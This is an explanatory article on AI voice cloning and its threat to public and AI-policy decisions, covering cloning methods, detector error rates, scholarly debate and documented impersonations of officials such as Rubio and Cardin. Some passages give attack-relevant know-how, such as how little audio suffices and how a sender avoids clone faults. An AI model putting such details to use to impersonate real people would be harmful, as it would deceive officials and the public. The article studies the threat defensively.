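# Voice cloning attacks on public figures and the risk to AI policy debate

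## How voices are cloned and how fake speech reaches its audience

Voice cloning is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to generate speech that sounds like a particular real person. Developers sell it for dubbing, voice-over and spoken assistants. Impersonators have used it to attribute invented words to presidents, ministers and candidates, both in public recordings and in messages to a single official. Cloned speech could also distort decisions about AI itself. A fairly small number of legislators, officials and company heads are responsible for AI governance, the making of laws, rules and agreements on how people develop and use AI. Most of them have spoken at length in public. How far a cloned voice could mislead them, or mislead others about them, depends partly on the quality of the copy and partly on who the listener is and what they can check.

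### From a sample to a voice

Most cloning builds on text-to-speech, the generation of speech from written text. *Voice Cloning*, a survey by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), divides such a system into three components. Text analysis determines how to pronounce the written words, for instance by expanding numbers and converting spelling into speech sounds. An acoustic model then predicts the speech's rhythm, intonation, and timbre, the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. Finally, a vocoder turns those predictions into an audible waveform. Cloning mostly changes the acoustic model, so that it predicts the timbre and manner of a chosen person.

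Developers can make that change in two ways. They can fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its internal settings using recordings of the person, or they can leave it unchanged and add a speaker encoder, a network that converts a short clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two clips of the same person should give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. Researchers therefore measure how closely a clone resembles the person by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that of a genuine recording. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means no resemblance. Different encoders give different scores for the same pair of clips, so scores from studies that use different encoders cannot be compared directly.

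*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only a short clip of a person's speech to clone their voice. An embedding of 1,024 numbers conveys the general timbre. The encoded clip, which lasted between 1.2 and 4 seconds in training, is placed at the start of the audio sequence, and the model generates the rest to match it. On 674 test sentences by 30 speakers, the larger version of the system came closer to the real voices than any of its rivals, but it got 5.8% of the words wrong, against about 1% for the four rivals that produce only speech. Mikheev and colleagues explain that most speech-only systems re-render the voice as if it had been recorded in a studio, which makes the words clearer but the voice less like the speaker's.

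Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. It keeps the content of what one speaker says while matching the voice of another (Zhang, Tian and Duan, *Conan*, 2025). An impostor talks and the software changes the voice, so a person who can react chooses the words and controls much of the timing. Azzuni and El Saddik reserve the term "voice cloning" for text-to-speech and leave conversion out of their survey. That distinction is reasonable for technical work, but it makes no difference to the listener. In the wider sense, a cloned voice is any synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person.

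The two methods suit different uses. Text-to-speech suits a prepared message, since the sender can generate it repeatedly and keep the best version. A live call needs speech with little delay, which favours conversion. *RT-VC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured delay of 61.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. *MeanVC* (2025) gives a total of about 212 milliseconds on a single processor core, of which 160 are spent waiting for a chunk of speech to fill. *Zero-VC* (2026) reduces the delay built into the method, which excludes computing time, below the 40 to 60 milliseconds usual in systems of its type. Delays like these would not stand out on an internet call. But Zhang and colleagues found that live systems still had difficulty preserving what the speaker said and sounding natural.

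Text-to-speech is becoming fast enough for live conversation. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a developer's report on a commercial Turkish system, gives a delay of 109 milliseconds between receiving the text and producing the first sound in a cloned voice. At that speed, the slow step is composing the reply, which a language model can do. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) expected scammers to move from fixed recordings to impersonations that respond in real time.

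### How much speech a clone needs

Published estimates of the recorded speech needed to clone a voice range from three seconds to five minutes. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) says modern systems need 3 to 10 seconds, and Lyu says they need "a few seconds". The Decoder's *An attacker used AI to impersonate Secretary Rubio and contact high-ranking officials* gives 15 to 20 seconds for a public figure. *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime* (Lasa, Alobera and López, 2025), written for a security firm that sells simulated attacks, gives "as little as five minutes" for a realistic clone. Much of this variation comes from different standards for how convincing the clone must be. A voice that a stranger would take for a minister's is easier to produce than one that would convince the minister's colleagues throughout a conversation.

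Measurements show where extra sample audio stops helping. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated the likeness of clones at 3.87 when the sample lasted 2 seconds, 4.02 at 6 seconds and 4.03 at 8. The margins of error were about 0.1 either way, so even the difference between 2 and 8 seconds is barely detectable. The broadest test is *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 18 open-source cloning systems with 204 speakers and 14,370 test items. Likeness rose steeply up to roughly 8 to 12 seconds of sample audio and slowly after that, although the stronger systems kept improving.

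A few seconds of speech are enough to make a recognisable copy of a voice, and fine-tuning on a few minutes makes the copy distinctly closer. When Saygili and colleagues cloned voices from a single short clip, similarity rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but longer clips made the output unintelligible. Fine-tuning on one to five minutes of speech raised similarity to about 0.77, compared with 0.66 for instant clones of the same speakers. Both comparisons rest on four speakers. The developers advise against reading much into differences below 0.05, but the gain from fine-tuning was 0.11.

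### What still spoils a clone

The benchmark by Jin and colleagues measured how voice cloning systems perform outside the clean conditions of most tests. Background noise in the sample had little effect on word accuracy in about half of the systems and reduced it to varying degrees in the others. When other people talked over the target, every system produced speech that was less natural and less like the target's voice, and the effect grew as the other voices got louder. Saygili and colleagues found worse results for one system, which skipped between 29% and 49% of the words when the noise had about a sixteenth of the power of the speech.

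All 18 systems also made more mistakes in long texts than in short ones. The most accurate system got 1% of the words wrong on one of the English sets but 13% in Chinese, and another went from 3% to 47%. When the sample was in one language and the new speech in another, the systems often reproduced the voice better than the words. Performance across languages varies with the model. The Turkish system scored only 0.41 for similarity when it worked from an English recording, while a larger model trained by the same team reached 0.64.

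Emotion is harder to assess. Jin and colleagues had the systems read telephone scam scripts, full of urgency and reassurance, and found that the emotion in the voice matched the text less well than it did with neutral sentences. However, another AI model judged the match, and a small check with human listeners only loosely supported its scores. On a three-point scale, clips the model had rated higher scored 1.83 with the listeners, and clips it had rated lower scored 1.58.

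Compression and telephone lines degraded the output of every system, but this offers little reassurance. The tests compared each clone with the same clone before transmission, whereas a person on the phone compares it with a memory of the real speaker, whose voice also loses everything outside roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz over the phone. Averages over thousands of items also don't describe a single attack very well, because a sender can avoid most of the faults listed here by keeping the message short, staying in one language and discarding failed attempts.

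Public figures' speeches, hearings and broadcast interviews supply hours of audio, much of it recorded close to a microphone with nobody else talking, so clean samples are easy to find. Azzuni and El Saddik set five minutes as the upper limit for cloning from limited data because more is hard to obtain in real life, but that is plainly untrue for a minister or the head of an AI company. In Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams*, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of the voice-fraud firm Pindrop, also noted how much audio of public figures is available, but added that ordinary people are just as much at risk. If a few seconds suffice, he is right that anyone's voice can be copied. Public figures still offer an attacker a choice of clean samples, enough material for fine-tuning, and an audience that already knows the voice.

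Speakers can protect their recordings by adding faint noise designed to be imperceptible to people and to disrupt cloning. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these methods made clones from most systems less similar to the speaker's voice, and that noise-removal software only partly undid the effect. The method doesn't protect recordings that are already online. Cloning services can also require the speaker's consent when they sell a clone. For instant clones, the service that Saygili and colleagues describe relies on the user's statement that the speaker has agreed, and it has no further rule for the voices of public figures.

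### Three forms of attack

A mass call or advertisement carries one recording to thousands of strangers, as the robocalls imitating President Biden did before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Each recipient hears the voice once, probably while doing something else, and cannot ask it questions. The recording therefore has to convince each listener for less than a minute, and the campaign has to last only until the vote or deadline it is meant to influence. The fake is likely to be exposed because so many people receive a copy, including the office of the person imitated, reporters, phone companies and, in the case of an advertisement, the platform that was paid to run it. It is uncertain whether any of them will act before the message has influenced its audience.

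A supposedly leaked recording is meant to reach the public through social media and the press. If the content matters, journalists, opponents and audio analysts will replay it for days, analyze it with software and compare it with genuine speech, so it faces a far harder test than a robocall. A conversation may also need several speakers, strong emotion and some length, all of which cloning systems handle badly. But people expect a secret recording to be muffled and to begin mid-conversation, so they can mistake defects that would ruin an advertisement for signs of authenticity. The person supposedly recorded is the first who could expose a fake, but also has an obvious motive to deny a genuine recording. Others who attended the alleged meeting make better witnesses, but if there was no meeting, somebody has to prove that it never happened.

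A private approach to an official has the smallest audience, often one person. In 2025 an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted foreign ministers and American politicians this way. A voicemail has to convince the recipient over one or two hearings and withstand any checks they make before acting on it. The Decoder notes that voicemail is especially effective because it requires no interaction. A live call has to stay convincing for minutes to someone who may know the real person well, and not knowing about a shared acquaintance or last week's meeting could expose the caller sooner than any flaw in the sound. Hardly anyone else can help detect the fake, because reporters have no copy and the provider of an encrypted messaging service cannot inspect the message. The recipient has to become suspicious and contact the supposed sender some other way. Calling a known number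 would usually settle the matter, so this form of attack is the easiest to defeat, but it can succeed if the recipient fails to check even once.

### False alarms, missed fakes and the equal error rate

A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a recording contains synthetic speech. To turn that score into a label, somebody must choose a threshold, τ. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, the detector labels recording *x* synthetic if its score *s(x)* is at least τ. Its mistakes are either false alarms, which are real recordings labeled synthetic, or missed fakes, which are synthetic recordings labeled real.

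Raising a detector's threshold makes it wrongly flag fewer real recordings but miss more clones. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where it makes both mistakes equally often. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 10 of 100 real recordings and misses 10 of 100 clones has an equal error rate of 10%. Guessing would give 50%. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on the output of their 18 cloning systems, and the median equal error rate ranged from 0.7% for the system whose speech was easiest to detect to 41% for the hardest. They acknowledge that some of that separation may reflect differences in recording conditions and have little to do with synthesis.

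The equal error rate is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to using them, because it does not depend on how common fakes are. If the detector in the example screens 1,000 recordings, 10 of them cloned, at the 10% threshold it catches 9 of the clones but also flags 99 of the 990 real recordings. Only one flagged recording in twelve is fake. Which mistake is worse also depends on the recording. For an official's voicemail, a missed fake is the greater danger, since a false alarm means only one extra telephone call. For a leaked recording, a false alarm may be worse, because a politician could use it to dismiss something that was really said.

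Speaker verification software tests whether a voice matches stored recordings of a claimed speaker. It can reject the right person or accept the wrong one. At the threshold of 0.45 that Saygili and colleagues chose for checking customers' identities, both error rates were about 0.5%, though the false rejection rate is based on only 84 genuine pairs of recordings. The impostors in that test were other people speaking in their own voices. Instant clones from the same system had an average similarity of around 0.66 to the person they copied. If the two measurements use the same kind of embedding, a typical clone would pass, and the developers have blocked their service from generating the sentences that the check asks people to read.

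## Three views of how dangerous cloned voices are to public decisions

A cloned voice distorts a public decision only if somebody acts differently because of it. An official might grant a request, a voter might stay at home, or a committee might ignore a genuine recording because its subject called it fake. Writers disagree about which of these to worry about, and some doubt that any of them happens often enough to justify new laws. Most of their arguments concern deepfakes in general (realistic but false images, video or audio of real people), and some apply less well to voices.

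### Deception when there is no time to check

Some decisions are made at a fixed time and cannot be reversed. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, an American law review article, call such moments "decisional chokepoints". One of their examples is a professional sports draft, where teams take turns choosing new players. If a video of a player behaving badly appears just before the draft, cautious teams will choose someone else, and the player cannot recover the lost place even if the video is later shown to be fake. Elections are also chokepoints of this kind, and summit meetings can be.

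The case for alarm rests on three premises. Almost anyone can now imitate a public figure convincingly. People facing an urgent, irreversible decision often cannot check a voice before they act, or do not think to. Governments, campaigns and fraudsters all have reasons to exploit this. On this view, a cloned voice will sooner or later change an important decision, and exposing the fake afterwards will not undo the result.

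Chesney and Citron argued early that access would widen. They reasoned that a dangerous technology spreads slowly only when it needs something scarce, such as enriched uranium. Making a deepfake mainly takes knowledge, which academics and companies have their own reasons to publish. Scientific American interviewed Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, for *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. The article describes the change as complete, with imitation that once took time, skill and special tools now available on demand.

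In remarks on the Rubio impostor that Crooks and Liars (2025) reproduces from the Washington Post, Farid said that such an operation needs no sophisticated actor and often succeeds because officials are careless about data security. His explanation of why people fail to check therefore has little to do with the quality of the copy. He considers the impersonation easy once attackers have the phone numbers behind an official's account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and he advised keeping government business off Signal and other insecure channels. Matthew Hodgson, chief executive of the messaging company Element, similarly says in eWeek's *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat* that consumer apps lack the identity controls governments need. Hodgson's company could benefit from that diagnosis, but it agrees with Farid's, and both men's remedies would work just as well against a human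 mimic.

Detection software may not help a hurried listener either. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Farid was saying deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had built to spot them.

In May 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned of a slower kind of deception, a campaign of text and voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Axios reports that it targeted many current and former officials and their contacts. The senders used AI-generated voice messages to build rapport before trying to get into personal accounts, according to a summary of the notice in Avatier's *Deepfake voice*, a security vendor's glossary. In such a scheme, the senders only need the voice message to keep the recipient talking somewhere they control. The case for alarm covers this scheme as well as fakes released on the eve of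 an election, when voters have no time to check them. More time would help those voters, but not an official who may already have all week to check a friendly voicemail and see no reason to.

Legislators have mostly been concerned with voters. By December 2025, 26 US states had laws on political deepfakes, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. Most of these laws require campaigns to disclose their use of AI or bar people from distributing deepfakes right before an election. A ban that applies only in the last weeks follows directly from the idea of a chokepoint, since a candidate has time to answer a lie that an opponent tells months before the vote.

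Chesney and Citron do not find past failures reassuring. Before the French presidential election of 2017, Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and published many. The operation failed because the attackers left traces, found little scandalous material and released the documents early enough for Macron's team and the press to discredit them. The team had also planted false documents in its own systems to confuse thieves. Chesney and Citron point out that a more careful attacker could avoid nearly all of these obstacles by inventing something worse, adding convincing audio and releasing it as the polls opened.

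Another of their cases applies even better to voices. In 2018 somebody altered a photograph of Emma González, a student campaigning for gun control, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution. Chesney and Citron give three reasons why the harm stayed limited: the real photograph was already in circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the fakes were poor. None of those conditions holds for a good cloned voicemail to a minister, since there is no original to compare it with and no reporter listening.

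They conclude that well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". This reasoning is sound if the chance of success per attempt stays constant. For example, if each serious attempt had an independent 1% chance of changing a result, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But the chance per attempt may shrink as officials and newsrooms gain experience, and if it shrinks fast enough, the chance of at least one success may never come near certainty. The prediction also has no date, so a decade in which no fake changed an outcome would not refute it.

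### The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics argue that false claims succeed because people want them, and that people who want them can already find plenty. In their view, crude methods of producing false claims also work about as well as advanced ones. They conclude that supply was never the constraint, so better technology will make little difference, and a broad law against it will burden honest users without making the public much harder to deceive.

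Most of this argument comes from *Misinformation reloaded?* by Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023). More misinformation would spread further only if it had been scarce or if many people had looked for it and failed to find it, and they see no evidence of either. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they differ from other users in traits such as low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to it. People's attention is also limited, so a thousand extra fakes would mostly compete with one another.

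Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar argument about quality. Photoshop has long let people produce convincing false images, yet journalists and fact-checkers have more trouble with real pictures presented out of context and simple edits such as cropping than with deepfakes. High production quality can even make a fake seem less authentic. The equivalents in audio would be an impersonation or a genuine sentence taken out of context. Generative AI can also improve reliable news. Because people consume much more reliable content than misinformation, the researchers estimate that misinformation's appeal would have to increase 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misinformation gained more attention than reliable content did. For example, if people spend 50 minutes on reliable material for every minute on falsehoods, making the reliable material 2% more attractive gains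 it one minute. Falsehoods would have to become twice as attractive to gain the same.

On messages tailored to individuals, the three authors reply that reaching people costs more than writing the messages, and that political persuasion usually has small effects. This part of their case relied on the limits of 2023 language models, so it is the part that later progress is most likely to have weakened. Simon and Altay repeated the main conclusion after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), arguing that the predicted large effects did not appear and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Much of the dispute over the 2024 record is about how to interpret one count of 78 election deepfakes.

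The argument from demand fits some voice attacks better than others. It fits a supposedly leaked recording, which spreads because people who already dislike the speaker pass it on. It fits a robocall less well, since the call arrives whether or not anyone wants it. It hardly applies to an official who gets a voicemail from an apparent colleague, because the official has good reason to want the truth. Simon, Altay and Mercier do not claim that it does. They name identity theft and scams among the problems that alarm about misinformation could overshadow, and they limit their conclusions mainly to wealthy democracies with competitive media. They also set aside as speculative the possibility that AI might form relationships with large numbers of people and then mislead them. The FBI's warning two years later described much the same method, used on selected officials and their contacts rather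 than the mass public.

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) objects to broad rules, specifically Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on what their systems generate, and requires people who make deepfakes to label them, although RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that the labelling duty covers only content people make as part of their jobs. Masnick argues that the EU wrote the rule against a threat that never really materialised. He says that people have correctly identified most AI-altered content, and that deepfakes have mainly served as an excuse for politicians and others caught on camera behaving badly. He also argues that the mark shows only whether someone used AI, not how, so readers who are hostile to all AI can accuse an author who used it only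 to review a draft. In his view, this harms people who use the tools properly.

Masnick's example is a text watermark that Anthropic had begun to add to the output of its Claude models. It makes some word choices slightly more likely than others, and software with the right key can find the pattern in a long enough passage. Masnick acknowledges that the EU's code of practice did not call for this when a model had only corrected or translated somebody's text. Anthropic marked that text too, partly because the cases are hard to separate. Some of the burden he describes therefore comes from how one company complied, not from the law.

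Still, the complaint also applies to sound. United Nations University points out that Article 50(2) covers synthetic audio along with images, video and text. A speech that a minister has had dubbed into another language and a forged confession in the same minister's voice would both carry a mark, and a listener could not tell from the mark alone which was honest. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that several of the Article's obligations may apply to a single system. Broadcasters objected on similar grounds. The European Broadcasting Union's press release *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) reports a letter warning that the definition of a deepfake was so broad that it would force trusted media to label far too much of their output.

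Two parts of Masnick's case are weaker than the rest. He infers that deepfakes do little harm because people have identified most of them, but his tally would not include a fake that nobody recognised. He also wrote on 20 August 2026, less than three weeks after the rules took effect. Audio generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), so his account of the rules' drawbacks was a forecast where cloned voices were concerned. An impostor will ignore a duty to label, but a mark that the cloning service adds automatically does not depend on the user's honesty. Supporters of the EU rule can fairly say that Masnick does not address this.

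### Doubt about real recordings

A person can try to escape the consequences of a real recording by claiming it is fake, without cloning anything. Chesney and Citron gave this advantage its usual name, the liar's dividend. They distinguish it from the other harms in their survey, which all come from persuading people that something false took place.

They reason that recordings could once be used to hold powerful people to account because audiences assumed that nobody could easily have invented them. As people learn that anyone can fake a voice, that assumption weakens for all recordings, including authentic ones. A politician embarrassed by a real recording can then call it fake without having to prove it, because doubt is enough. The dividend grows, in their words, "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. A liar could also fabricate a second recording that seems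 to contradict the first, but they consider that riskier because somebody may expose the forgery.

Suppose a listener hears a recording of a politician saying something scandalous. Let *h* be the listener's estimate, before hearing it, of the probability that the politician said such a thing. Let *r* be the chance that a genuine recording would surface if the politician had said it, and *f* the chance that a convincing fake would surface if not. The listener should then believe the recording with probability *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 10%, and that *h* is 5% for a loyal supporter and 60% for an opponent. If both put *f* at 0.1%, the supporter ends up 84% sure that the recording is real and the opponent 99% sure. If both put *f* at 2%, the opponent is still 88% sure, but the supporter is only 21% sure. Because *f* is what listeners believe about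 fakes, warnings can raise it even if nobody makes a fake.

Chesney and Citron expected the damage to go beyond single scandals. News organisations might hesitate to report real events for fear that the evidence was fake. They also argue that if the public comes to treat truth as a matter of opinion, power goes to the people whose opinions are most prominent, which helps authoritarian leaders. A cybersecurity expert who works with political campaigns expressed a similar worry in an October 2026 CBS News report, *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*: "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything."

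Simon, Altay and Mercier dispute that the technology is to blame. They reply that people could fake evidence plausibly for decades before generative AI, and that public figures were already disowning real recordings, as Donald Trump did when he questioned the so-called Access Hollywood tape. In their view, whether a denial works depends on partisanship and on how far the audience already trusts the person making it. The arithmetic suggests that both sides may be partly right. When *f* is near zero, the supporter and the opponent reach almost the same conclusion despite their politics. Their prior opinions, and so their partisanship, decide the matter only once the technology has made fakes seem plausible. It is still unclear whether cloned voices have raised people's estimate of *f* much above where photo editing and human mimics had left it. Only experiments with real audiences can settle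 that, and Simon, Altay and Mercier thought the evidence from them limited.

### Where the views are compatible

Chesney and Citron hold two of these positions at once, and the two are compatible because the same clone can deceive one official and later give another an excuse. The sceptics' case is also partly compatible with the case for alarm. Simon, Altay and Mercier are mainly concerned with effects across a large public, where small effects average out, while Farid and the FBI are concerned with particular officials who may each make one bad decision. Cloned voices could leave almost every election unchanged and still cause a serious breach in somebody's private messages.

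They also overlap on the law more than their rhetoric suggests. Chesney and Citron oppose a flat ban on deepfakes because it would stop harmless editing, discourage parody and let governments prosecute unpopular speakers. They favour narrow prohibitions, such as laws against impersonating government officials, which they say free speech can easily accommodate because a lie about who is speaking only makes it harder for listeners to judge what they hear. Masnick's objections to marking would not apply to such a law. Simon, Altay and Mercier say they are not against regulation, and they expect journalists and fact-checkers to need new ways to establish where material came from.

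The positions do conflict on public warnings. If deception is the main danger, officials and voters should hear about it often. Chesney and Citron accept that each successful warning also helps liars, and Simon, Altay and Mercier add that excessive alarm can reduce trust in accurate news. The conflict is milder for warnings like the FBI's, which describe a specific scheme and let recipients protect themselves by confirming a request through a known contact. Telling the public that no recording is trustworthy encourages doubt without giving people anything else to do.

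### The questions that divide them

The most important question in the dispute between the alarmed and the sceptical is whether attacks have changed decisions. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against this in elections than in diplomacy. A successful fake in an election would leave many copies, but an official fooled by a voicemail may never find out, and one who does has good reason to keep quiet.

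It also matters whether people or software can tell a clone from the real speaker, and how fast. Reliable detection during the call would remove much of the reason for alarm. Detection that took a week would come too late to help at a chokepoint, but it could still show that a leaked recording was genuine. Detection matters less to the sceptics' view, because they expect people who want to believe something to accept even a crude fake.

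Being able to prove that real recordings are real would do the most to reduce the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron doubted in 2019 that authentication systems would achieve much until one became common enough for the large platforms to require it. They feared that some people would instead use commercial alibi services to record their whole lives so they could disprove fakes, giving up much of their privacy. Even a good authentication system might not stop secret recordings from being dismissed as fake, since a whistleblower may not want to attach proof of where a file came from.

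AI governance may be more exposed than other public business, because a small number of much-recorded people make the decisions and few outsiders can judge their technical claims. On the other hand, legislation usually takes months, most of it happens in writing, and the participants can telephone one another. Sceptics would add that fear of cloned voices could itself distort AI policy, even in a country where no impostor had ever fooled an official. Barthold, in *AI, Misinformation, and Witchcraft*, describes AI-generated misinformation as one of the "bright shiny objects" around which people write bad legislation, while the harder question of how people form beliefs goes unstudied.

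## Cloned voices in private approaches to officials

The recipient of a private impersonation may believe the voice for a while, hand over information, an account or money, or even make a public decision they would not otherwise have made. In the best-documented approaches of 2024 to 2026, some recipients clearly believed the impersonator and some clearly suffered losses, but nobody has shown that any approach changed a public decision. In several of these cases, voice cloning is only suspected.

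### Messages in the names of Marco Rubio and Susie Wiles

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened a Signal account with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which resembles an official email address but is not the one Rubio uses. The Washington Post's *Marco Rubio Impersonated with Voice AI reached senior government officials* (2025) made public a State Department cable of 3 July about the impersonation. According to the cable, the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) identifies the member of Congress as a senator. At least two of the five received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text message inviting them to talk there, so the cable doesn't establish that all five heard a voice.

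The department did not know who was responsible. According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor "likely aimed" to use AI-generated text and voice messages to get access to information or accounts. Officials declined to discuss what the messages contained, so the only publicly known request is the invitation to talk on Signal. Eleven days after the cable, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked Rubio to describe the messages and any suspect, in a letter published by the Democratic members of a House committee on competition with China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

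It is also not publicly known what gave the impostor away. The Washington Post could not establish whether any of the recipients had replied. One official told Lee that the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", and Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease*, found no public evidence that anyone was fooled. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told Goldman that the attempt failed because it missed a moment when the recipients were vulnerable, not because it was badly made. Her explanation can only be a guess, since nobody has described how the recipients reacted, and it conflicts with the official's low opinion of how well the hoaxes were made.

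An earlier impostor posed as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 May 2025 that senators, governors and business executives had been getting text messages and calls in her name. Collins and Treene report in *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump's most powerful advisers* that the impostor contacted only prominent people on the contact list in her personal phone. This led Wiles to believe that someone had hacked it, though investigators had not explained how. The Western Journal, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the impostor asked a lawmaker to draw up a list of people the president could pardon, and that the FBI did not think a foreign nation was behind the messages.

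Some people who received the calls heard a voice like Susie Wiles's. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* says that AI "may" have generated it, while The Western Journal says that the calls used AI. Both summarise the same newspaper report, so The Western Journal's firmer wording adds no evidence.

Some recipients at first took the texts for official White House requests. Others noticed that the messages did not sound like Wiles, and the calls and texts did not come from her number. Several contacted the White House to ask whether she had really written, which is how it learned of the impostor. The known loss is the contact list. Nobody has said whether the lawmaker sent any names, though a list of names would have disclosed the lawmaker's preferences to the impostor without reaching the president. Krebs on Security (2025)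 reports that FBI agents later briefed congressional staff on securing their phones, and that Senator Ron Wyden complained that the FBI was not recommending the stronger protections already built into most phones.

### The FBI's two warnings

The FBI issued its first warning on 15 May 2025, before either case became public. It said the campaign of texts and AI-generated voice messages had begun in April 2025. One of the senders' methods was to establish rapport and then send a malicious link, which they claimed would move the conversation to another messaging platform. They could then use contact details from a captured account to approach other officials.

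Seven months later, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dated the activity back to at least 2023. The people impersonated now included White House and Cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and the targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances. The approach usually began with an ordinary text message. After a brief exchange on a subject the recipient knew well, the sender asked to move to an encrypted application.

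The conversation there could turn to current events or relations between two countries, including questions about trade and security negotiations. Some senders offered a meeting with the president, and others said a company was considering the recipient for its board. Their requests included copies of a passport, a transfer of money abroad, an introduction to someone else, and an authentication code that would let the sender sync a device with the recipient's contact list. The questions about negotiations bear most directly on public policy. A recipient who answered them might never notice a loss, because no money would be missing and every account would still work.

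The two warnings show that the FBI considers such approaches persistent and varied. They don't give the number of people targeted, how many complied, the total losses or the share of messages that contained a voice. The State Department thought the Rubio messages resembled an incident in May that the FBI had investigated, but neither has said publicly that the same group was behind both.

The FBI advises people to verify the caller independently and to agree a secret word with their families. It also tells them to listen closely to tone and word choice, though it concedes that a real voice and a clone "can sound nearly identical". Word choice is the more useful clue, and some of the people who received only texts from the false Wiles recognized the impersonation by it.

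### Video calls to Ben Cardin and Thanos Dokos

In September 2024, Ben Cardin, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, spoke on a live Zoom video call with someone impersonating Dmytro Kuleba, who had until recently been Ukraine's foreign minister. The call followed a 19 September email to his office from someone claiming to be Kuleba. According to a Senate security notice described in NBC News' *Sen. Ben Cardin says he was targeted by apparent deepfake call* (2024), the caller's appearance and voice were consistent with earlier meetings that Cardin and his staff had had with the real Kuleba.

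The caller aroused suspicion by asking politically charged questions about the coming US election and pressing Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russian territory. The Senate's security office thought the caller was probably trying to bait Cardin into commenting on a candidate. Cardin and his staff ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. Cardin later said that the deception had become clear "immediately", but according to the notice, the call lasted long enough for several such questions. Nobody has reported that Cardin disclosed anything of value.

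Kuleba suspected Russian pranksters, saying in a statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (2024) that he was "99 percent sure" they were responsible. Congressional aides said the caller had probably used deepfake technology, and the security office called the attempt unusually sophisticated, but neither published a technical analysis. Earlier that year, David Cameron, then British foreign secretary, had also taken a video call from somebody posing as Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine.

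A similar approach worked better in Greece. In a video that became public in early July 2026, Thanos Dokos, national security adviser to Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis, talks to a man he believes is Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's national security council. The callers were Vovan and Lexus, two Russians known for hoaxing foreign leaders. According to To Vima, Dokos later said that nothing had made him suspicious: "It was live, I could see him, the way I see you now." The hoax came to light because the pranksters published the recording.

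The pranksters' pretext was a Ukrainian drone recently found off the Greek island of Lefkada, and they suggested that something similar could happen again. Dokos asked them to prevent it. He explained that Greece would hold elections within months and warned that another accident could cause the government serious trouble and bring a very strong reaction. An adversary could use that remark about the government's vulnerability. Euro2day's *PASOK* reports that the opposition party also claimed he shared information about a Greek intelligence mission to Kyiv. The government replied that he had disclosed nothing confidential or classified and refused to dismiss him.

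The prime minister's office attributed the deception to "highly advanced artificial intelligence technology". Vladimir Kuznetsov, known as Vovan, ridiculed this and said, "We simply wrote an email from Gmail to his office". The two statements are compatible, because Kuznetsov was explaining how the pair got the meeting, while Dokos was explaining why he believed it was real once it began. Each side also has an interest in its own version, since the Greek government looks less careless if it was fooled by advanced technology than by a free email account. Dokos's description suggests a synthetic face. It is not publicly known whether the pranksters also cloned Umerov's voice or one of them simply spoke as him.

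### Ministers' voices used to obtain money

Fraudsters have also impersonated senior officials to deceive private citizens. These cases are only indirect evidence of whether decision-makers can be deceived, because the victims who paid were businesspeople. But they were experienced and handled large sums, and their losses are easier to confirm than a leak of information.

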